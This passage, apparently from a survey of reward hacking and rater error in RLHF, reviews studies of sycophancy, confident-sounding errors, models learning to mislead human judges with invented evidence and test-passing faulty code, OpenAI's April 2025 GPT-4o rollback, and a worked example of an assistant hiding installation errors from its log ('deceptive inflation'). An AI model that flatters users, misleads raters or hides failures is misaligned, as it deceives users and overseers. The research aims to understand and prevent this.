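Length was also an early concern in research on chat models. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) credit Singhal and colleagues with finding that length correlates with the labels in preference datasets. Bharadwaj and colleagues extended the question to five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each trait, they had a language model rewrite 100 answers to exaggerate it, then rewrite the results to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, other side effects of rewriting were less likely to explain the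 preference. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict served as the human preference.

The researchers tested four reward models trained on the same set of comparisons. Across the five traits, the models' rankings differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs, but the rate varied widely by trait.

People and reward models both seem to favor list formatting. The reward models scored the list-formatted answer higher 89.5% of the time but differed from the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. In a sample of the training data, when only one answer in a pair had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. If designers consider these lists excessive, much of the problem comes from the raters' preferences.

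Jargon and vagueness look more like reward-model errors, with disagreement above 50%. When only one of two answers had jargon, the training labels favoured that answer just 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have extended this small preference to cases where people reject the trait. On average, the amount of a trait correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices on the rewritten pairs.

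Some of the disagreement in these figures may come from raters having different standards, because the people who judged the rewritten answers were not the ones who had labelled the training data. Near-ties can also inflate disagreement. If people are evenly divided on every pair and their majority verdict is effectively random, any reward model will disagree with it half the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial language models as judges. The models chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who uses such a model instead of fresh raters could therefore misdiagnose the failure, because the model may approve output that people would reject.

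### What "reward hacking" covers

Researchers don't use a separate term for each failure. Gao and colleagues call both "overoptimization". They describe the mismatch between labels and human intent as an additional source of overoptimization, and treat over-optimising a reward model as a special case of reward hacking. Under that usage, the 2019 model's copying and the garbled gymnastics summary are both examples of overoptimization.

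Bharadwaj and colleagues use "reward hacking" to describe policies that optimise features which "diverge from human preferences". That describes the gymnastics summary well. But the raters preferred the copied summaries, so the description fits the policy that copied only if "human" means the researchers.

Aouad and colleagues treat over-optimisation and reward hacking as the same thing, which they say can be defined as the point at which more proxy reward means strictly less true reward. Under this definition, the copier may not count as reward hacking, even if true reward is measured by what the designers wanted. Its summaries were far more accurate than the original GPT-2's, so training probably improved them overall. But it learned to copy when the designers wanted good paraphrases, and a test that checks only for a fall in quality would miss this failure.

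In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither side effect appeared without the penalty. They call this a new type of reward hacking, in which correcting the reward to remove one bias redirects the policy towards another.

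The analysis compares a learned reward with a "true reward" and has no separate term for what raters prefer. The unwanted confidence could therefore come from raters who like confident answers or from a reward model that overestimates how much they do. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because raters did not judge the new answers.

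## The same failure in chat assistants

People who rate a chat assistant often have no source text to check its answers against. They may be judging a claim about a subject they don't know, or a reply to their own opinion. Research since 2023 has found that these raters tend to favour answers that agree with the user or sound confident, including some that are wrong.

### Agreement with the user

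Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, they asked a factual question and replied to the assistant's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 admitted to a mistake on 42% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 98%. The assistants also changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones.

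To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers examined the helpfulness comparisons in hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers chose between two responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then fitted the model

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big),$$

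where $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are level. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters care about that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward built from named traits instead of a network's score. It predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

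All else equal, no single feature moved the raters' preference by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. By the amplification formula given earlier, a KL penalty of 0.1 would turn even a 56% preference into an elevenfold increase in the odds that the model agrees with the user.

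The designers wanted some of that agreement. The questions put to GPT-4 covered preferences, biases and beliefs together, so a response that respected a user's request for vegetarian recipes would count as a match, and so would one that endorsed a false belief. The analysis shows that raters rewarded agreement, but it can't show how much of that agreement was sycophantic.

In a further experiment, each prompt had a user state one of 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and ask for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive paragraph endorsing the misconception higher than a one-sentence correction like "That seems wrong to me" 95% of the time. A sensible reader might also have marked down these corrections because they explained nothing. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the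 hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

Even this comparison favored the falsehoods. Sharma and colleagues asked a language model for deceptive paragraphs, sampled 4,096 and kept the one that another of Anthropic's reward models scored highest. They describe no such selection for the truthful explanations. Some of the 45% may therefore result from reward-model exploitation.

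Crowd-workers without internet access also compared the endorsements with the explanations, with five workers judging each pair. They usually chose the explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The raters therefore erred in the same direction as the reward model, so more comparisons from similar people might not correct the model on the hard cases.

The experiment shows that a good argument for a falsehood can persuade people who cannot check it. It does not measure how much people like being told they are right, because these crowd-workers were not the users who held the misconceptions.

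When the researchers used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to the user's tastes and repeated the user's mistakes. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

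Sharma and colleagues also added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation that the reward model scored. The model then selected less sycophantic answers, so it could distinguish truthful answers from sycophantic ones to some extent. This suggests that its ordinary scores reflected a preference learned in training as well as any lack of ability.

### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured rater error without a reward model. The researchers gave several language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd-workers then marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers also checked a sample of the answers.

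The table gives the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found an error. An inconsistency is a place where the answer misrepresents something in the request, such as an article it was meant to summarise.

| Tone of the answer | Factual errors, crowd-workers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowd-workers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
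| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

The crowd-workers reported factual errors three times as often in cautious answers as in authoritative ones, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in the authoritative answers as in the cautious ones. The researchers found factual errors in about 11 authoritative answers for every one in which the crowd-workers reported an error.

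The researchers' percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 authoritative ones. These samples are small, so the authoritative answers may not really have been less accurate. The researchers also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. But for the crowd-workers to be right about how accuracy differed with tone, the authoritative answers would need to have a lower true error rate than the cautious ones, and the researchers counted the opposite.

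The crowd-workers were told to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but they probably had little time to do so. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for each pair of answers checked, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour. At that rate, a worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Judging an answer by its tone is much quicker than checking its facts, just as recognising a copied sentence is quicker than checking a paraphrase.

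Average overall ratings also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Other crowd-workers gave these ratings, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, a refusal lowered an answer's overall score more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less. The raters in that experiment passed a check for carelessness more than 97% of the time by marking down answers that belonged to a different question. Such a check cannot detect a trust in confident prose that most raters share.

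It is less certain whether training then makes models more assertive. At a given quality score, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models, trained on preference scores by a different method. The models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

### Answers that mislead the rater

Raters have some habits, such as trusting confident prose, before the model's training starts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training can also make raters worse at judging a model's output. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could measure intended quality directly.

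In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to algorithmic problems. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. In both tasks, people earned more money for correct judgements.

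Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice with PPO. One run used a reward model fitted to earlier human judgements of similar arguments, made without a time limit. The other used a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters. In a pilot study, people had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

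The researchers then compared how raters judged each model's output before and after training:

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgements | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
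| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

Suppose a model is correct a fraction $c$ of the time, and raters approve a fraction $t$ of its correct outputs and $f$ of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is then

$$ct + (1-c)f.$$

RLHF is supposed to raise approval by raising $c$. In these experiments, $c$ barely changed, while $f$ rose by 18 to 24 points. In the reading run based on earlier judgements, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

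The raters worked at least as hard after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes for both reading models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained programming model's output, writing more varied tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes after the models were trained, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the same training procedure made the models more accurate and much less misleading, which points to the reward as the cause.

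The raters' comments help explain why they were fooled. Before training, the reading model's defenses of wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited invented evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence looked authoritative, such as economic statistics supporting a wrong answer about academic publishing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so raters had to rely more on their tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58% of the benchmark's.

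This resembles labeler-preference failure by the practical tests in the previous section, because new raters approved of outputs that failed the intended standard. However, these raters made a different kind of mistake from those in 2019. A rater who approves a faulty program presumably wants a working one and would withdraw the approval on learning that it fails, whereas someone who picks a copied summary can see what it says and may well pick it again on reflection.

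This difference affects when designers could discover the problem. OpenAI could in principle have found the preference for copying by studying labels on the original GPT-2's summaries. Wen and colleagues' raters already approved 41% of one untrained model's wrong answers, but nobody could have measured the rise to 65% before training, because the more persuasive arguments did not yet exist.

The two kinds of mistake also overlap. The programming reward was based on the existing habit of testing programs on a few simple inputs. The policy learned to pass such tests so well that its faulty programs also passed tests that raters invented later.

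The programming experiment had no learned reward model, so errors in fitting one cannot explain its result. The two-test reward also matched the raters' judgements almost as well as one person's judgements matched another's, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63. In the reading task, part of the effect may have started as exploitation of the reward model and then worked on people too. Knowing how well the reward models predicted raters' judgements of the trained model's arguments would help settle the question, but Wen and colleagues do not report this.

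The raters' time limits restrict what the experiment can show. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Raters had only three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument, and they were wrong more than 40% of the time even before training. Wen and colleagues did not test people with more time or different levels of ability. The programming result is also statistically weaker, with ten raters and a p-value of 0.049.

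### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to having "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), within days.

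The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's own users. OpenAI had found this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But user ratings can also favour agreeable answers, and the company thought they had probably amplified the sycophancy.

User feedback was one of several suspected causes. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some conversations but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither account reports a training run with one change left out, so it is unknown how much the user ratings contributed.

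The evidence before release was mixed. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' positive response, and later said this was "the wrong call".

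The A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Similar raters therefore supplied both the training data and the test, a weakness that Ziegler and colleagues called "perilous" in 2019. The expert testers were closer to the designers' standard because they knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the intended standard was much clearer than in the 2019 experiments, whose instructions did not cover copying. Users in the A/B tests liked the new model but the designers objected to it, which fits labeler-preference failure. However, the evidence is thin. OpenAI did not publish approval rates or any information on how well its reward signals predicted users' ratings, and it said that the A/B tests had not measured sycophancy in enough detail.

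By the Sunday after release, OpenAI had concluded from two days of monitoring, which included user feedback, that the behaviour was wrong. Users' opinions may have changed with longer use. A person might enjoy one flattering reply but dislike constant flattery, and a thumbs-up records only the reaction to a single reply. The full release also reached many more people, since ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, and some of them may have objected from the start.

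OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, and then restored the previous version of the model. It said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily and add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good, and planned to let volunteers try some models before launch.

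### Votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, ranks models using votes from its visitors. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one, without any instructions from the models' designers. The site uses no reward model to produce the ranking, so an undesirable preference can only come from the voters.

In 2024 the site's operators responded to complaints from people who wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the order changed when the operators controlled for answer length and markdown, the codes that produce headings, lists and bold text. In Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a commentator who read individual contests noticed GPT-4o-mini's distinctive use of lists and line breaks. He also thought that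 Claude refused slightly too many requests, which is a difference in substance, not style.

A simple way to control for style is to add a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma(z_A - z_B)\big).$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z_A$ and $z_B$ measure a feature of their answers, such as length, and $\gamma$ is how strongly voters favor that feature. After fitting all the terms, the operator ranks the models by $s$ alone. Suppose model A wins 60% of its contests with model B, a log-odds advantage of 0.41, and 0.20 of that comes from A's longer answers. If their answers were equally long, A's expected win rate would be about 55%.

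Even a small voter preference for one format over another can change how chat assistants rank. On the Elo scale, which converts win rates into points, a model that wins 55% of the time is about 35 points ahead of its opponent. A developer whose model matches a rival on content could gain that lead by changing only the formatting, if the new format led voters to choose the model 55% of the time.

The operators added more controls after noticing that newer models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a version that also counts emojis and sorts answers into five groups from very negative to very positive. As Arena acknowledges, this analysis is observational, and cheerful answers may also tend to be better. If so, the control will remove some of the credit a good model deserves.

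Style control also doesn't settle whether a preference for style is an error. A well-placed list can make an answer easier to use, and LMSYS treats presentation as a normal part of what people prefer. The site shows rankings with and without style control. A developer who wants accurate answers has reason to distrust the uncorrected ranking, but one who wants to know which answers visitors enjoy may not.

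The votes can affect models as well as rankings, because developers use them as training data. One of Wen and colleagues' reward models was trained on voters' general preferences between chatbot answers. Those voters had not been asked about the passages in the reading task, but the reward model still learned to favour arguments that misled other people about those passages.

### Sycophancy in recent models

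Later work has tried to find when in training sycophancy appears. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 publicly available versions of models from five families, taken from different stages, including the base model, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and training on preferences.

One behaviour they measured was capitulation, in which a model gives an answer and then drops it when the user objects. Capitulation was largely absent from the base models and present in every post-trained version. When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of the post-trained models gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. The researchers therefore cannot attribute capitulation to ordinary uncertainty, which would lead models to give up low-confidence answers more often.

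This does not show that raters' preferences caused the capitulation. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, where a model can learn to defer to users by imitating polite example conversations before it trains on any comparisons. Yao and colleagues also report that sycophancy takes two forms with different origins, so a single explanation is unlikely to cover all sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues' theorems explain how a bias in comparisons could grow during training. They consider the earlier evidence on RLHF and sycophancy mostly observational, and say it often fails to distinguish the effects of the learned reward from those of the optimisation method. A direct test would need the raters' own preferences, the reward model's scores and the trained model's behaviour.

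The raters' preferences are the least studied of these. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field and found five main ways of measuring sycophancy, none of which assesses how people perceive the answers. Researchers usually count how often a model changes its answer or agrees with a false claim. Those counts show whether a model defers to its users, but a user might see the same reply as flattery, good manners or a reasonable change of mind.

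Sharma et al. and Bharadwaj et al. asked people to judge sycophantic answers, but those people were reading replies to someone else. ChatGPT users who press thumbs-up are usually rating replies to themselves, and OpenAI has not published how much more often they press it when the model agrees with them.

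## Why comparisons alone cannot reveal rater error

Even a complete record of ChatGPT users' ratings would not show how much of their preference for agreement was mistaken. A thumbs-up or a comparison records which output someone favoured but not why, so a choice made for a good reason can look the same as a careless one.

### One reward gap, several explanations

Let $D$ be the number of points by which the best-fitting reward model scores one summary above another. It has two parts,

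$$D = q + b,$$

where $q$ is the difference in intended quality and $b$ is the raters' bias, both in log-odds like the reward model's scores. The raters' choices determine $D$ but not how it divides. Whatever value of $q$ a designer proposes, setting $b = D - q$ makes it fit the labels perfectly.

Suppose a copied summary scores 0.4 points above a reworded one, so raters choose it about 60% of the time. The copy may be more accurate, and the raters may value accuracy exactly as the designers do. Or the two summaries may be equally good, and the raters may pick the copy because it is quicker to check. The reworded summary could even be better, if the raters' preference for easy checking outweighs its advantage in quality.

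| Explanation | Quality gap $q$ | Bias $b$ | Raters choose the copy | Best copying rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copy is more accurate | 0.4 | 0 | 60% | 83% |
| Equal quality, with a shortcut | 0 | 0.4 | 60% | 8% |
| The rewording is better, with a stronger shortcut | −0.85 | 1.25 | 60% | 0.002% |

The last column applies the earlier formula for the best policy to $q$ alone, with a base copying rate of 8% and a KL penalty of 0.1. A designer who believes the first explanation should leave the reward as it is, while one who believes the second should subtract 0.4 from the score of every copy. Collecting more labels would make the estimate of 0.4 more precise but would not show which explanation is correct.

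Comparing more summaries doesn't help either. With ten summaries of an article, the labels determine nine preference gaps, but there are nine quality differences and nine biases to find.

Carefully chosen pairs can rule out some explanations. Researchers could match copies with paraphrases they have checked and found equally accurate. If raters still chose the copy 60% of the time, a difference in accuracy could not be the reason. But this test relies on the researchers' checks as well as the labels, and it would not show that the raters were wrong to prefer the original wording. A reader who distrusts machine paraphrases may have a good reason to prefer it.

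Standard RLHF avoids the problem by assuming that $b$ is zero. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) restates an earlier proof that comparisons can identify the true value of every outcome, up to a constant added to all of them. The proof assumes that raters see everything that happened and choose according to the logistic rule applied to true value. Such raters make random errors but have no systematic bias.

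### Richer data and the problem of mistakes

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano, who led the team behind the 2020 summarisation study, argues that even the richest possible data on human behaviour would not be enough to infer what people want. Comparisons are only a small part of that data. He imagines a researcher with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The researcher must find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano calls this problem "easy" because it removes all the difficulties of data and computation, but he considers it wide open.

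Researchers usually judge a model of behaviour by its accuracy, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only reproduces that person's behaviour, mistakes included. To do better than the person, a system also needs a model of which behaviours are mistakes. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair". Accuracy can't guide the choice of error model, because the same behaviour fits many different accounts of what went wrong.

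The lookup table would include the person's answers to the question "Was that choice a mistake?", but the researcher would still have to decide which answers to trust, because people's answers can depend on how and when someone asks.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is about right. Summarising a Reddit post also looks like a narrow task, but the 2019 raters' errors probably favoured copied summaries, a bias that a model treating errors as random noise would not have captured.

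### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that choosing the simplest theory that fits people's behaviour does not reliably separate what they want from the mistakes they make. The paper describes a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the observed behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

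Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour $\pi$, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. For example, a rater who always picks the copied summary may want copies and choose well, may have no preference and pick copies out of habit, or may dislike copies and reliably choose the worst option by their own standard.

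The last possibility sounds absurd, but it always fits. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R),$$

so reversing both the person's wants and the person's competence leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Armstrong and Mindermann use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, to test whether simplicity can exclude such pairs. Given any compatible pair, a program can compute the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines of code can turn that behaviour into a crude pair, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that picks the highest reward. The crude pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Reversing the signs also takes very little code, so a sensible account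 of a person and its exact opposite are about equally complex.

The argument assumes that the observer already knows the person's behaviour and environment perfectly, so watching for longer would not help. It puts no limits on the planner. It also assumes a programming language in which the basic steps are short, since someone could design a language that encodes the right answer in one character.

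"About equally complex" still allows small differences in program length, and these could matter a great deal. Under a standard simplicity rule, each extra bit of program halves a theory's weight, so 10 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. But the theorem does not show whether the sensible account or its opposite would be shorter.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is much more complex than the crude ones. A sensible account has to specify the strength of every bias in every situation. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

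Identifying rater error requires assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They point out that people often agree about when someone else has acted irrationally, which suggests that people already share some of these assumptions. The logistic choice rule is one such assumption, but it is too strong if raters are biased.

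In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) prefer to assume that people make good use of limited time and attention (*resource rationality*). A choice made after long thought is then better evidence of a person's values than a hurried one. This leads to a testable prediction that raters who pick copied summaries to save time should do so less often when they have plenty of time, while raters who value the original wording should pick them just as often. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply.

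### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater's error is easier to define when the rater wants the right thing but can't see what happened. Lang and colleagues analyse this case. Let $s$ be the full course of events, $G(s)$ its true value, and $o$ the part that the rater sees. The rater's belief $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability that the rater gives to $s$ after seeing $o$. The rater then values the observation at

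$$\sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s),$$

which is the average value of everything that might have happened. Standard RLHF treats the rater's choices as if they were about $s$ itself. If each course of events always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons, training rewards the policy for how good events look to the rater.

In one example, an AI assistant is meant to install software and the rater reads a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure.

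For example, suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −4, a hidden failure −5, and skipping the installation 0. Attempts succeed half the time. When the rater sees an empty log, they think there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, so they value the log at $0.2 \times (-5) = -1$.

| Assistant's policy | Average true value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
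| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1 |

Training would therefore teach the assistant to hide errors unless the rater thought there was more than an 80% chance that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The policy looks better than a truly optimal one because the rater overestimates it more. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating it. For example, an assistant might fill the log with unwanted detail because the rater would otherwise assume it had done nothing. Lang and colleagues prove that when training favours a suboptimal policy over a truly optimal one, the favoured policy must have at least one of these faults.

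Knowing exactly what the rater believes can help, but it may not be enough. In the researchers' version of the example, a successful installation produces the same message whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the rater thinks these two cases are equally likely and values the message at 6. That rating is consistent with a true value of 6 in both cases, but also with 2 when errors are left visible and 10 when they are suppressed. A system that inferred the second pair of values would still learn to suppress errors.

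In four small experiments with simulated raters, standard training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the raters' beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck because, under their theory, the labels did not determine which policy was best.

The 2019 raters could have read the whole post, but a rater who doesn't check a paraphrase against it is in much the same position as one who can't. Either may change their mind on learning more.

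Sometimes only the model has the facts that raters lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras will show and a planning algorithm that searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those plans would tamper with the cameras, and the prediction model might contain information about the tampering that never appears on screen. Raters could give better feedback if they had that information, but Lang and colleagues describe extracting it as an unsolved problem.

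### Raters who want different things

Labels can also look biased because raters disagree about what makes a good output. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. It includes the rater's identity, their instructions, and any lapse of judgement. The reward model has to average over all of these.

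If a reward model can give any output any score and is trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, it ranks outputs by their *Borda count*. An output's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another output.

The result may match nobody's ranking. Suppose half the raters care most about exact wording and the other half about readability. They compare four summaries of a post in pairs, and each rater always picks the one they rank higher. The table shows how many of the other three summaries each one beats.

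| Summary | Raters who want exact wording | Raters who want readability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Lightly reworded | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Vague | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Freely paraphrased | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

The lightly reworded summary gets the highest reward, although neither group ranks it first. It may be a good compromise. But a designer who wanted free paraphrases might conclude that the raters were biased towards the source's wording, even though half of them ranked the summaries exactly as the designer did.

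Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar mixture in Anthropic's hh-rlhf data. Raters chose the more helpful response in one half of the data and the more harmless one in the other. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher on 52.4% of these prompts and the harmlessness model on 3.7%. The combined model did so on 25.1%, which matches neither the helpfulness judgments nor the harmlessness judgments.

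Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from customers, most of whom have high incomes and don't want to read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. Suppose 80% of customers lose 1 point of value from reading about the grants and 20% gain 10. Including the information adds an average of 1.2 points per customer, but answers that include it lose 80% of comparisons. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

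The learned ranking matches average value when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option. A copying shortcut does not meet this condition because it helps only the copied summaries.

To detect hidden context, the researchers had the reward model predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single score. They then calculated how much of the variation in value came from the outputs themselves. In one version of the method, this share was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. They had not told the model which dataset each comparison came from. This method can reveal that raters apply different standards, but it would miss a shortcut they all use, because their choices would be consistent.

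In the earlier example, the three in seven raters who always pick the copy may be using a shortcut, or they may want the original wording. Their labels would be the same in either case, but they are wrong only if they are using a shortcut.

### Whose standard counts

The designers' case is that whoever sets the raters' job decides what counts as doing it well. Stiennon and colleagues define their task as producing the best possible summaries "according to our judgments" and say they hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. A rater who prefers something else may have good taste but has still given the wrong answer. OpenAI adds in its post on the study that training on human feedback can optimise a well-defined behaviour but cannot determine what that behaviour should be.

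A difference between a rater and one researcher is weak evidence of rater error, because designers also make mistakes and disagree with each other. In the 2020 study, two researchers chose the same summary only 73% of the time, and the researchers' recheck of the news summaries mostly supported the raters. This doesn't defeat the designers' case, since an employer can set a task without being a perfect judge of the results.

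Stiennon and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary. For more complex goals, where people may disagree about the right behaviour, they say researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate "gold standard", and that people from the affected groups should help define good behaviour and work as raters. This warning applies more to chat assistants than to the 2019 summaries, because people can reasonably disagree about how much comfort or candour they want from an assistant.

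Hiring affected people changes whose preferences are in the data but not how training combines them. In the Pell Grant example, the poorer students were already among the raters, and their preference still lost. Tan and colleagues suggest choosing more raters from the groups most exposed to a harm, or giving the most weight to whoever objects most strongly. They note that people in these groups often know more about the harm, so their labels may be better informed as well as fairer. Someone still has to choose the weights, because the comparisons don't determine them.

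Tan and colleagues make the deeper objection that preferences are the wrong target altogether. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and a bare ranking discards both. Some values may also have no common scale, so a rater might be unable to say whether an accurate summary that omits the main point is better or worse than a complete one with a small error. A forced choice between them still produces a label, and training fits the reward model to that label as if it measured their relative value.

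On this view, raters in RLHF usually judge how well an output meets a criterion, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than report what they personally want. Their labels are evidence about that criterion. AI systems should follow standards that suit their role and are negotiated by the people concerned. Treating labels as judgments against a criterion makes rater error easier to define, since a rater can misapply a criterion just as an examiner can mark an answer wrongly.

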